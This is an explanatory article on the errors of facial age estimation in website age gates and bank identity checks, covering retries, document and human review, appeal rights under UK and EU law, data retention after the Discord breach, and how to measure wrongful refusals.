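FinCEN doesn't define "much older", and it warns that no single red flag necessarily indicates wrongdoing. A bank is supposed to weigh the surrounding facts. In its alert, FinCEN suggests checking, for example, whether the photo appears in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, and it recommends live video or audio checks, which can expose a fake identity. If the woman's live face matched her passport and nothing else looked odd, a 13-year gap would be a poor reason to report her. A mistake is more serious at this stage because US law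 forbids the bank to tell her that it has filed a report, so she would have no chance to explain.

In the UK, banks and other firms warn one another about suspected fraud through a shared database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. Its members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, and over 242,000 of them were identity fraud, according to *What is Fraudscape 2026*, an article by the law firm Gherson. An entry, known as a Cifas marker, can affect a person's dealings with other firms. In one Financial Ombudsman Service case, a man discovered that HSBC had registered a marker against him only when he had trouble arranging insurance. He said that someone had stolen his phone and used his identity.

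A firm needs more than a hunch to register a marker, but it doesn't need proof. In a case against Barclays involving an altered bank statement, the Financial Ombudsman Service said reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough, and let the marker stand. Gherson's *What is a CIFAS marker* adds that the evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", and warns that automated decisions made at speed can produce unfair markers.

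Banks sometimes register fraud markers wrongly. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that Santander had acted unfairly because it relied on information from third parties and didn't investigate whether the application itself was fraudulent. The ombudsman saw no evidence of a false identity or of anyone misusing the customer's details, which is what that type of marker is meant to record. In another case, the ombudsman told HSBC to remove a marker because the bank's evidence fell short of Cifas's rules, but the customer received no compensation because he had also made a mistake. Cynergy admitted that it had registered its marker by mistake and removed it after two months. It apologised but offered no money.

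A protective marker prompts firms to take extra care with applications in a person's name, without accusing that person of fraud. This can still slow applications for someone who has done nothing wrong. In a complaint about TSB, the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that a protective marker should lapse within 13 months.

None of these disputes appears to have started with an age estimate, so there is no ruling on whether a mismatch flag alone could support a marker. On the Santander reasoning it shouldn't, because a flag from a supplier's software is also third-party information that the bank has yet to investigate. And a flag with a precision of 4% gives a bank little reason to believe that a particular customer is a fraudster.

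An age mismatch can have worse consequences once firms share it, even though the evidence stays the same. In Synctera's list, an age mismatch leads only to a review, but a customer whose email address, phone number or social security number is on an alert list is automatically rejected. If one firm put the woman on such a list because of an age mismatch, the next could reject her without seeing the 13-year gap or the passport that explains it.

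## Second checks and human review

When someone fails an age estimate, the service may let them try the camera again, ask for a document, check a bank's or mobile operator's records, or have a member of staff review the case. Each of these checks clears some honest people who were wrongly failed, but also introduces new errors.

### Another selfie

Another selfie can help if the first estimate was wrong because of random error, which changes from photo to photo, but not if the error persists across photos.

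In NIST's test, regula-000 let in 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, with one photo each. If its errors were purely random, the share who got in within three attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.024)³ ≈ 7%

If the errors were purely persistent, the share would stay at 2.4%.

Part of a real error persists across images, and part varies between them. NIST reports that age estimates for a 58-year-old man in a one-minute phone video stayed above or below his true age while varying by a few years from frame to frame. The estimates also tended to be higher in the first half of the video, when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

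Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 age estimation algorithms on Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, which give a rough measure of both average error and day-to-day variation. The median algorithm was wrong by 5.8 years on average, but its estimates changed by only about 1.6 years from one day to the next. The algorithm with the largest average error, 10.8 years, also varied least from day to day. A site that gets the same estimate from two selfies therefore has very little evidence that the estimate is right.

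A daily change of 1.6 years implies a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. The table assumes this random error in software with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, as in the earlier examples, so about a fifth of the variance is random. The table starts from regula-000's 2.4% for the 17-year-olds and from the normal-error formula for the 28-year-olds. "Any of three" means a visitor gets in if at least one of three selfies passes.

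| Rule at a challenge age of 25 | 17-year-olds who get in | 28-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| One selfie | 2.4% | 17% |
| Any of three, all error random | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Any of three, all error persistent | 2.4% | 17% |
| Any of three, mixed error | 4.7% | 8% |
| Average of three, mixed error | 1.7% | 15% |

With mixed error, three attempts halve the share of 28-year-olds who fail and double the share of 17-year-olds who get in. These figures are rough, because Kalina is one man who holds the camera the same way every day. Most people's selfies probably vary more.

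Retries are least likely to help the people whose ages the software gets most wrong. Under the same assumptions, at the gate with a challenge age of 21, Luke, a 22-year-old whose age the software estimated at 17, has about a 6% chance of passing on his second selfie. Maya, who is 16 with an estimate of 19, has an 8% chance, and Priya, who is 19 with an estimate of 20, has a 26% chance.

Averaging the three estimates is better than accepting the highest, because it slightly reduces both kinds of mistake. In an earlier NIST test, *Performance of Automated Age Estimation Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2014) found that using four photos of a person instead of one cut the mean absolute error by about a year. Software was much less accurate then, so the gain today is probably smaller. In a post for Regula, *NIST's Latest Evaluation of Age Estimation Solutions*, Terekhin (2025) recommends averaging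 over the frames of a short video. This is easier for the visitor but will remove less of the error than separate selfies would, because all the frames share the same room and camera.

NIST also measures how much each algorithm's age estimates for the same person vary within one sitting. It uses 30-second videos of 482 people sitting almost still, and calculates how far the estimates for each person are from that person's average. The results are on its website and are useful to sites that plan to allow retries.

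The site should also cap the number of attempts, probably at two or three. A photo too blurred to give an estimate shouldn't count towards the cap. The cap is harder to enforce than to set, because age estimation doesn't identify anyone. The site would have to store facial data to recognise a returning face, which would remove much of the method's privacy advantage. A cap for each device needs less data, but a child may use up a parent's attempts on a shared device. The site should move anyone who reaches the cap to a different kind of check instead of locking them out.

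A new selfie probably won't help the 61-year-old woman. Athar and colleagues found that estimates are too high for people younger than about 30 to 40 and too low for older people, so the next estimate of her age is likely to be too low as well.

### Changes of appearance and liveness checks

A retry also lets a visitor change their appearance. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested whether simple cosmetic changes could make software classify children under 13 as 13 or older. They digitally altered photos in four ways and ran them through seven research models. On average, the most effective change reversed 21% of the correct "under 13" results, and the least effective reversed 2.5%. The weakest model got 61% wrong after one change, while the most robust never got more than about 7% wrong.

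The most effective change worked on about 24% of Indian and Black children, compared with 14% of East Asian children. All four changes worked slightly more often on girls than on boys.

None of the models was a commercial age gate, no real child tried the changes in front of a camera, and the test used no buffer. A buffer would have absorbed some of the effect, since the most effective change added 2.9 years to the average estimate. At a challenge age of 25, three extra years would make a 17-year-old about as likely to pass as a 20-year-old. For regula-000, that would raise the 17-year-old's pass rate from 2.4% to about 12%. NIST's published rates don't account for these changes.

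Developers can reduce the weakness. Sarridis and colleagues retrained the final stage of the most vulnerable model, with altered pictures as 1% of the under-age examples. After the worst of the four changes, the model correctly classified 59% of children with ordinary training and 93% with a method that gives more weight to the kinds of picture a model tends to get wrong. A buyer can ask whether the supplier has run a similar test.

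A liveness check is meant to stop pictures and recordings, and Hanaoka notes that real systems usually need such protection. The check does little about altered appearance, because a child who looks older than usual is still a live person. A buyer should ask for separate evidence of how many tricks the check catches and how many honest users it rejects.

Stricter screening catches more tricks but also rejects more honest users. Suppose 2% of 100,000 attempts are tricks, and a liveness check catches 98% of them, the minimum in New York's rules, but also rejects 3% of honest users. It would stop 1,960 tricks and 2,940 honest people. Those people might have a cheap camera, be in a dark room, or be unable to hold a phone steady or follow on-screen instructions. Another selfie could easily fail for the same reason, so they need a route that doesn't use the camera. The site also shouldn't record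 a failed liveness check as attempted fraud, since most of the people who fail in this example are honest.

### A document

A document check helps Luke more than taking more selfies, because his driving licence shows his date of birth however young he looks. But some adults have no document, so they cannot pass this check.

In a post on Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla disputes the common claim that checking documents is accurate and estimating age from faces is not. A document is better evidence of age for anyone who has one, but it doesn't help the roughly 9% of US adults without a valid driving licence. Rescorla argues that the gate has wrongly rejected these adults, even if their cases are classed as failures to enrol and left out of the error rate.

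The table compares his estimates of the share of adults each method would reject, based on the ages of visitors to two sites. The last column comes from the earlier normal-error example.

| Site | Face, challenge age 20 | Driving licence | Face, challenge age 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6.9% | 11.3% | 16% |
| Pornhub | 13.5% | 13.5% | 29% |

At a challenge age of 20, a licence check rejects more of Facebook's adults than a face check does, while the two reject equal shares of Pornhub's adults. The results differ because Facebook's audience is older and some people of every age lack licences. Rescorla's figures for face checks are probably too high, as the section on choosing a challenge age explained, which would strengthen his case. At a challenge age of 25, however, the face check rejects more adults on both sites.

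The licence figures are also too high for a site that accepts passports, and they are of little use for countries where nearly everyone has an identity card. Still, a US regulator that required documents alone because they are "accurate" could shut out more adults than one that allowed face checks with a small buffer.

Most sites would offer a document check as a second step, so only people who fail both would be shut out. Rescorla estimates that about 20% of 18-year-olds would be, but the share could be anywhere from zero, if nobody fails both, to more than a third, if the same people fail both. Some people certainly do fail both, such as a person who won't show her face for religious reasons and so can't take the selfie or use a document check that compares faces. Face matching can also fail for people with visible facial differences.

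In the example with 100,000 young adult visitors, 29,300 needed a second check at a challenge age of 25. If a fifth of those adults had no licence, almost 5,900 would still be unable to get in.

A second method also gives children another chance to pass. If 2.4% of 17-year-olds pass the facial check and 2% of the rest get through with someone else's document, about 4.4% get in altogether. A site should measure false accepts for the whole sequence as well as for each step.

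### A bank or mobile-operator record

Some adults don't have an identity document available, or don't want to send one to an adult website. A bank or mobile operator that already knows a customer's age can confirm that the customer is over 18, ideally without sharing their date of birth. A credit card can also show that someone is an adult where issuers give cards only to adults.

This check can fail because a record describes the account holder, who may not be the person at the screen. If Maya's mother pays for Maya's phone, the operator may have only the mother's age, and Maya would pass. An adult whose parents still pay for his phone could fail if the operator lists him as a child.

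These records probably also miss many people who have no documents, since a bank normally has to identify a customer before it opens an account. Rescorla says further research would be needed to find out how many of the people who fail both earlier checks could use records. If records covered 80% of the 18-year-olds who fail both, the share left out would fall from 20% to 4%, but with 40% coverage it would fall only to 12%.

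A record is weaker evidence in a fraud check. If the 61-year-old woman's bank finds her name and date of birth at a credit agency, it knows that such a person exists, but an impostor with her passport would pass the same lookup. Proof that the applicant controls a long-standing account in that name would be stronger evidence, because an impostor couldn't get it from a stolen passport.

### A human reviewer

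Human reviewers can handle cases that the automatic steps can't, such as a badly worn passport, or the 35-year-old woman with Down syndrome whose age the software put at 8. They can also notice a scar or tattoo that face recognition may ignore. But they make many mistakes when comparing strangers' faces.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how many false matches human reviewers detect. They chose pairs of photos of different people that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched, at three levels of security. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one of four algorithms; nine pairs showed different people, and three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the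 same.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest level of security and 21% at the highest. A stricter setting leaves fewer false matches for people to catch, but the remaining pairs look more alike. They did worse on the genuine pairs, recognising only 67% of them, with "not sure" counted as "different".

The 67% is the more worrying figure for the 61-year-old woman. In the earlier example, a bank's age comparison flagged 15,000 honest customers and 600 who were lying. Suppose all 600 were impostors whom the face match had wrongly passed, and the bank's reviewers compared faces as accurately as the volunteers did. They would reject about 5,000 of the honest customers and catch between 470 and 550 of the impostors. The share of impostors would rise from one in 26 of the people flagged to about one in ten of those rejected, so most of the people rejected would still be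 honest customers.

A bank's reviewers would probably do better than this with ordinary customers. The genuine pairs in the experiment were the hardest for the algorithms to match, and the volunteers may have leaned towards answering "different" because most of the pairs were. Training would probably help too. But all the photos were high-quality, and many customers' selfies aren't.

The choice of software also affects reviewers' accuracy. At the highest security level, the volunteers' error rate on false matches varied almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own. A bank that relies on human review should therefore test its reviewers on the mistakes its own software makes.

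Guessing a customer's age is a different task from matching two faces, and the experiment didn't test it. Like the software, people tend to overestimate the ages of young faces and underestimate the ages of old ones. British shops tell cashiers to ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, which suggests retailers don't expect staff to tell 17 from 18 by eye. So if a reviewer at the bank also thinks the woman looks about 50, that adds little to the case against her.

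Human review adds even less if the reviewer has already seen the software's estimate. Someone who reads "estimated age 48" before looking at the photo will probably start from 48 and adjust. The alert also suggests that something is wrong. If the reviewer then agrees, the file seems to contain two findings against the woman, but the second depends partly on the first. Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithms' decisions from their volunteers to avoid this bias. They warn that reviewers at work often see such information and may catch fewer errors as a result. In the extreme case, if reviewers agreed with the flag equally often for honest and dishonest customers, its precision would stay at 4%.

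A bank can reduce the problem by having the reviewer first decide whether the selfie and the passport photo show the same person, without seeing the estimate or the reason for the alert. The reviewer should see the age gap only after recording an answer. The bank can also measure how often each reviewer is wrong by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, including honest customers whose ages the software misjudged by ten years or more.

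A reviewer who is still unsure should ask for different evidence, such as a reading of the passport's chip, because a colleague who looks at the same two photos may well make the same mistake.

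## Complaints and appeals

Luke, the 22-year-old whom the software took for 17, doesn't need to appeal if the website then accepts his driving licence. That is a fallback check, and nobody at the site has to decide whether the software was wrong. An appeal starts after the checking process has ended in a refusal. Someone with the authority to change the result reviews the case and, if the refusal was a mistake, reverses it and corrects the records.

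Suppose the photo on Luke's licence was taken when he was 17, the face match fails, and the site closes his account on the grounds that he is a child. Suppose too that the bank has refused the 61-year-old woman because of the 13-year gap between the age on her passport and the software's estimate. Both live in the UK and now need to appeal.

### The legal right to contest a decision

Data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. A business can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the business relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene,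 give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, lists the same three minimum safeguards for contract and consent.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a business can usually automate significant decisions if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

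Stricter rules apply in two cases. If a decision relies even partly on special category data, the business needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. Software also can't make a significant decision alone if the business's legal basis for using the data is one of the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests". Preventing crime is one of these interests, so a bank that uses it as the legal basis for flagging mismatches needs a person to make the final decision.

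The woman's right to contest the decision depends on whether someone properly reviewed the flag. If a member of staff only glanced at the alert and clicked "refuse", the decision probably still counts as automated, because the Act requires "meaningful human involvement". If the reviewer weighed the evidence, the four safeguards don't apply, even if their decision was wrong. She can still complain to the bank and, if it hasn't resolved the complaint after eight weeks, go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

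The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". By the same reasoning, a supplier's mismatch flag might itself count as an automated decision if a bank nearly always follows it.

Luke's legal position is weaker because losing access to one website may not be a significant effect. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published draft guidance on the new rules. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, significance under the draft depends partly on context, so an automatic freeze on a bank account could be significant for one person and not for another. A creator who earns a living on the site that closed Luke's account would have a stronger claim than he does.

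But the ICO expects websites to offer Luke an appeal. In *Age Assurance*, it asks any service whose automated age check could shut someone out to let them challenge the outcome, request a human review and have their information corrected. Ofcom and the ICO's joint statement of March 2026, also titled *Age Assurance*, gives the example of a pornography site whose tools for challenging a wrong age decision are accessible and prominent. A site that gave Luke no way to appeal would find it hard to show that it treats people's data fairly.

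Elsewhere, the rules apply mainly to platforms or public services:

- In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission warns that inaccurate age estimation may keep out children who are entitled to use a platform. It wants platforms to assess whether an age restriction is proportionate, publish the result and review the risks at least once a year. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints about suspended accounts for at least six months, and staff must supervise the decisions on them.
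- In Australia, guidance from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, expects platforms to give users a fair way to have an age decision reviewed.
- In the United States, NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, call for a complaints process that people can find and track, with staff who can override an algorithm. They are written for federal online services, so the woman couldn't rely on them against a private bank.

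### From the refusal to a corrected record

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires an explanation of the particular decision, which a general privacy notice can't provide. The explanation should cover the factors that contributed to the decision and any data from other organisations, and the business should include with it how to challenge the decision.

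A specific reason helps the person choose the right evidence. If the bank writes only "we could not verify your identity", the woman will probably send another scan of the same passport. If it explains that her selfie looks much younger than the age on her passport, she will know she has to prove the passport is hers. Luke needs to know that his face didn't match his licence, because he could then send a passport with a newer photo. Neither notice has to reveal the exact limit, since knowing it would help a thief choose a victim of a suitable age.

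An appeal should accept evidence that the original check did not, or it will probably reach the same result. Luke could offer a passport or a record from his bank. The woman could let the bank read her passport's chip and compare the photo with her face on a video call, or she could visit a branch. For children, the ICO suggests accepting additional information or a parent's consent where appropriate, which would help 16-year-olds who have no identity document.

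The person reviewing an appeal needs the power to change the decision, training in what the software can and can't do, and access to the data behind the original result. The ICO also expects the business to record how the reviewer reached a conclusion. Reviewers make mistakes too, as the experiments on face comparison showed, so it helps if the reviewer had no part in the original refusal.

An appeal can also fail because nobody accepts responsibility. The website tells Luke to contact its age-check supplier, and the supplier replies that it only returned an estimate and that the website closed the account. UK law makes the "controller" responsible, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In a case like Luke's, that is normally the website. The website can pay a supplier to handle appeals, but it has to make sure that somebody can reopen the account.

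Under the draft guidance, a business must act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month at most. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, provided it explains why within the first month. That wait may be tolerable for someone opening a savings account, but not for someone who needs an account to receive her wages. Someone challenging an age check will probably have given up long before then or found a site that doesn't check ages.

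**Access in the meantime.** A pornography site can't let Luke in while it considers his appeal, because any child could then get in by appealing. It can freeze his account instead of deleting it, and stop charging him for a subscription he can't use. A social media platform can give him the restricted version that teenagers get. The woman needs at least partial use of an account, and the law in some places allows a bank to open one with limits while it finishes its checks.

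**Correction of records.** If Luke wins, the site should record him as an adult and tell anyone it gave the wrong result to. The ICO also expects the business to check whether the software is still within the error limits it set.

The woman's record is harder to correct. The software did estimate her age as 48, so a log entry with that number is accurate. The mistake was to treat the estimate as evidence of fraud. The bank should mark the flag as false, withdraw any warning it has shared with other firms, and make sure the next selfie check doesn't reopen the case, or she may soon have to appeal again.

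### What a bank may not reveal

Laws against "tipping off" can limit what a bank tells a customer. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it. They then commit an offence if they reveal the report to the customer and this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The US ban on disclosing such reports has a similar effect.

These laws keep the report and any investigation confidential, but they don't stop a bank that has no suspicion yet from asking the woman about an age gap. Most mismatch flags should be resolved at this stage, since so few are correct. The bank can't delay a report once it has real suspicions, but it can avoid treating every unexplained gap as suspicious.

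A bank can also tip off a customer by staying silent. If it explains most refusals but not those where it has filed a report, a customer who hears nothing can guess why. It is safer to automatically send everyone with a mismatch flag the same explanation and request for evidence before anyone looks at the file, so that the message reveals nothing about what happens later.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets police forces and similar bodies withhold the safeguards when applying them would harm an investigation, as long as a human promptly reconsiders the decision. The article that applies to banks has no such exception, although other parts of data protection law may let a bank hold back details that would help a criminal. An outside reviewer is most useful when a bank holds back details. The Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence in confidence, so it can examine a refusal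 that the bank can't fully explain to the customer.

### Appeals on the large platforms

Platforms have often let people correct a wrong age estimate through a fallback check. When YouTube began estimating the ages of its US users from their activity in August 2025, adults wrongly classed as teenagers could correct the mistake with an identity document or a credit card. OpenAI introduced a similar system for ChatGPT in January 2026 and let adults confirm their age with a selfie, which Persona checks. Roblox started requiring age checks for chat at about the same time and let users correct a wrong result with an identity document or through a parent.

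These routes are quick and cheap because no staff member has to review the decision, and they are enough for most adults. They don't help someone like the 35-year-old with Down syndrome if the selfie fails and she has no document. In 2022, Instagram tested a method that required neither a selfie nor a document, in which three adult friends vouched for a user's age. Friends can lie, so this would be a poor defence for a pornography site, but a human reviewer could reasonably consider such evidence.

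Discord, a chat platform, offered something closer to a real appeal. Users banned for being under 13 could send a photo of themselves holding an identity document and a note with their username, and a person would review the photo. This gave them a way to regain access, but it also produced a large collection of images of faces and identity documents.

### The Discord breach

In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers had broken into a company that provided its customer support. Discord estimated that the hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the company had used to review age appeals. Biometric Update points out that the breach affected the appeals system, not the age estimation system, and that Discord's partner had kept data for too long.

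The breach is therefore mainly evidence about what happens to people whom an age check gets wrong, and only weak evidence that estimating age from a selfie is dangerous. Someone who passes on the first selfie may leave no data behind, while someone who has to appeal hands over a passport, and an inaccurate system makes more people appeal.

The sooner a business deletes the documents it collects for appeals, the fewer a thief can steal. Suppose a platform receives 200 of these documents a day. If it deletes each one after seven days, a hacker who copies everything will get about 1,400. If it keeps them for a year, the hacker will get about 73,000. Better security makes a breach less likely but doesn't reduce the number of people affected if one happens.

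The law also discourages keeping data from age checks. The ICO's formal opinion, *Age assurance*, includes a rule against keeping information for longer than necessary. Lueks and colleagues conclude that EU law as a whole pushes designers towards one-off estimates and anonymous proofs of age, and away from central stores of identity documents. Australian law requires platforms to destroy information collected for the minimum-age check once they have used it for that purpose.

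But deleting everything immediately can make an appeal harder. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should see the original data, and if the site deleted Luke's selfie a second after the estimate, nobody can check whether it was blurred. The site could instead delete the selfies of everyone who passes and offer to keep a rejected one for a short time, such as 14 days, in case the person appeals. For most appeals against an age gate, the old selfie hardly matters, because a passport will show the person's age.

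After an appeal, the site needs to keep only the result, the reason, the type of evidence, the software version and the date. It doesn't need the passport number or the picture. A bank has to keep more because anti-money-laundering rules require it to hold identity records for years. It should still store them in its own secure system and not leave copies in a support company's inbox.

### Does age estimation use biometric data?

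If Luke's age estimate used special category data, UK law would place tighter limits on letting software refuse him in a significant decision. Whether it did is disputed, because the GDPR has one test for biometric data and another for special category data. Data from a face is biometric if technical processing makes it able to "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification. It becomes special category data only if the business uses it to identify someone.

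Suppliers rely on the second test. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech*, Yoti objected to an ICO opinion on age checks in 2021 and argued, with support from outside lawyers, that its age estimation involved no special category data. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, reports that the ICO agreed with Yoti in 2022, after working with it in a test programme. The ICO left open whether the data was biometric under the first test. In 2019, the EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of cameras that classify people by age or sex without creating a template to identify them.

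The other side relies on the first test, arguing that the numbers a neural network produces from a face might be enough to recognise the person. Under the ICO's 2024 guidance, data may be biometric if it could identify someone, even if nobody intends to use it that way and even if it exists only briefly. Some laws don't require identification at all. Illinois courts have applied the state's biometric privacy law to companies that extract face geometry from photographs, whatever their purpose, and damages are $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The EU's AI Act leaves identification out of its definition of biometric data and lists age among the categories a biometric system might sort people into.

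Marshalkin tested whether the numbers inside age estimation software can be used to identify people. Marshalkin took these numbers from successive layers of 14 models, including age estimators and, for comparison, a face recognition model, and used them to judge whether two photos showed the same person. US government guidelines for identity checks allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and recommend that fewer than 5% of genuine pairs fail. The age estimators fell far short of this standard, even when Marshalkin allowed one false match in 100. Marshalkin then trained a new recognition component on top of them, but it still did poorly on the harder sets of photos.

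This is good evidence about the kind of software it tested, although Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which sells one of the age estimators. It doesn't cover every age estimator, because those in the study were trained without any identification task. Athar and colleagues built Aadhaar's SwinAge on a network that had already learned face recognition. They left that network unchanged, and it holds 28.9 million of the software's 36 million parameters. The numbers SwinAge computes from a face could therefore quite possibly identify the person, even though it outputs only an age. A buyer should ask what network a supplier started from and whether anything except the age ever leaves the computer's memory.

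Suppliers argue that age gates don't process special category data under UK law. For an ordinary age gate that deletes the selfie, they have the better argument, because the site isn't trying to identify anyone. That argument isn't reliable for a site with users in Illinois.

Whether a particular use is lawful doesn't depend only on whether the data is classed as biometric. In July 2025, the French data protection authority, CNIL, ruled against age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops because they were "neither necessary nor proportionate". The cameras processed the images locally and stored nothing, but they analysed every customer who came in. CNIL didn't need to decide whether the data was biometric to reach this conclusion.

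The dispute also matters less once someone appeals. When a site compares Luke's new selfie with his passport, it is trying to identify him, so the stricter rules apply whatever the status of the original estimate. They also apply to the woman's bank, because it matched her face to her passport before it estimated her age. If the bank relied even partly on that match when it refused her, the limits on automated decisions with special category data apply too.

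### Aadhaar's safeguards

India's Aadhaar programme shows how to reduce the harm from a flag while it is under review. According to Athar and colleagues, the programme lets enrolment continue, tells a person flagged by SwinAge that a manual check is required, and lets them contest the flag before the supervisor of the quality checks. The system logs age gaps for audits but doesn't turn them into a lasting risk score for the person.

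The last safeguard would help the 61-year-old woman most. Her bank's flag could affect later applications if other firms see it, while an Aadhaar flag is supposed to have no further effect once a reviewer has cleared it. Letting enrolment continue also makes delay a problem for the authority, which gives it a reason to finish the review.

The study doesn't show how well these safeguards work for real applicants. It mentions telling people that a manual check is needed, but not telling them that their apparent age is the reason. It also mentions no deadline and no appeal outside the authority, and someone who had trouble getting a pension because of a wrong date of birth would need both.

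A bank can copy only part of Aadhaar's approach. Aadhaar can let an enrolment continue because it can correct the record later, but a bank that gives an impostor full use of an account may never recover the money. An account with a low spending limit is a reasonable compromise where the law allows it.

### A minimum appeal procedure

The following would be enough for most age gates and banks. The time limits are suggestions, well inside the legal maximum.

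1. Put the reason and a link to the appeal in the refusal itself. People who have lost access to their account must be able to use the link without logging in.
2. Accept at least two kinds of evidence, one of which doesn't need a camera, and charge nothing.
3. Give the case to someone who wasn't involved in the refusal and can reverse it without asking the supplier.
4. Decide within three working days for an age gate and ten for a bank. If the business needs longer, it should tell the person why.
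5. Freeze the account during the appeal without deleting anything, and offer limited access where that is safe and lawful.
6. Send a written answer. If the refusal stands, the answer should explain what other evidence might change it and where to complain next, such as the ICO or the Financial Ombudsman Service.
7. If the refusal was wrong, correct every copy of the result within a week and prevent the same flag from returning. Whatever the outcome, delete evidence that the law doesn't require the business to keep.

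### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

A site may receive few appeals even if it wrongly refuses many adults, so a business could mistake a low number of appeals for a sign that its system works well. In the earlier example with 100,000 young adult visitors, about 5,900 could not get in because they failed the face check and had no driving licence. If 2% of them appealed and nine in ten of those succeeded, the site would receive about 118 appeals and reverse about 106 refusals. It could truthfully report that about one adult visitor in 1,000 appeals, even though it wrongly shut out 59 in 1,000.

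The number of wrongful refusals depends on how many of the people affected bother to appeal:

wrongful refusals = successful appeals ÷ (share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The figures above give 106 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about 5,900 wrongful refusals. If half of the wrongly refused people had appealed, the same 106 successes would mean about 240. The site's operator knows the number of successful appeals but not the share of people who appealed, so it can't tell these situations apart. Many people won't appeal because they don't want to send a passport to a pornography site, don't know they can, or have already gone elsewhere.

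The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. The ICO's draft guidance rightly treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the refusals were correct, that reviewers tend to agree with the software, or that honest people can't produce the evidence the business wants.

Comparing overturn rates between groups can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first, 200 appeal and 180 succeed, an overturn rate of 90%. In the second, 50 appeal and 30 succeed, a rate of 60%, because fewer of them have a second document. A manager who saw only these rates might conclude that the software is more often right about the second group, even though all 2,000 refusals were wrong. The bank should look at how many people in each group it refuses, how many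 appeal and how many succeed, and should also audit the software's error rates.

The UK Home Office's age assessments of young asylum seekers are a useful model for reporting, although officials make these decisions without facial age estimation. According to POST, officials initially judged 43% of 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026 to be adults. Of the people they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% were later found to be children. The 17% figure is more informative than an overturn rate because it is a share of all the original decisions, not just those that were challenged. It is probably still too low, since some children wrongly treated as adults may never have had a second assessment.

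A bank can get a better estimate by offering a free second check to a random sample of refused applicants who didn't appeal. If it contacts 300 of them, and 180 prove who they are, 10 fail the check and 110 don't reply, then between 60% and 97% of the refusals in the sample were wrong. Even the lower figure would show that the bank has a serious problem. The ICO warns that spot checks can't replace a person's right to ask for a review, so the bank would have to do both. This is harder for an age gate, because many of the people it turns away leave no contact details.

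Every month, the business should look at these figures:

- final refusals, meaning people who failed the estimate and every fallback check, as a share of all applicants
- the share of refused people who appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed, by age, sex and any other group that people are willing to declare
- the cause of each reversed refusal, such as the age estimate, the face match, the document scan or a member of staff
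- the typical waiting time, the time within which nine out of ten people get an answer, and the number of cases past the deadline
- the number of people whom the system flags again after a reviewer has cleared them
- the number of documents still in storage after their deletion date, which should be zero
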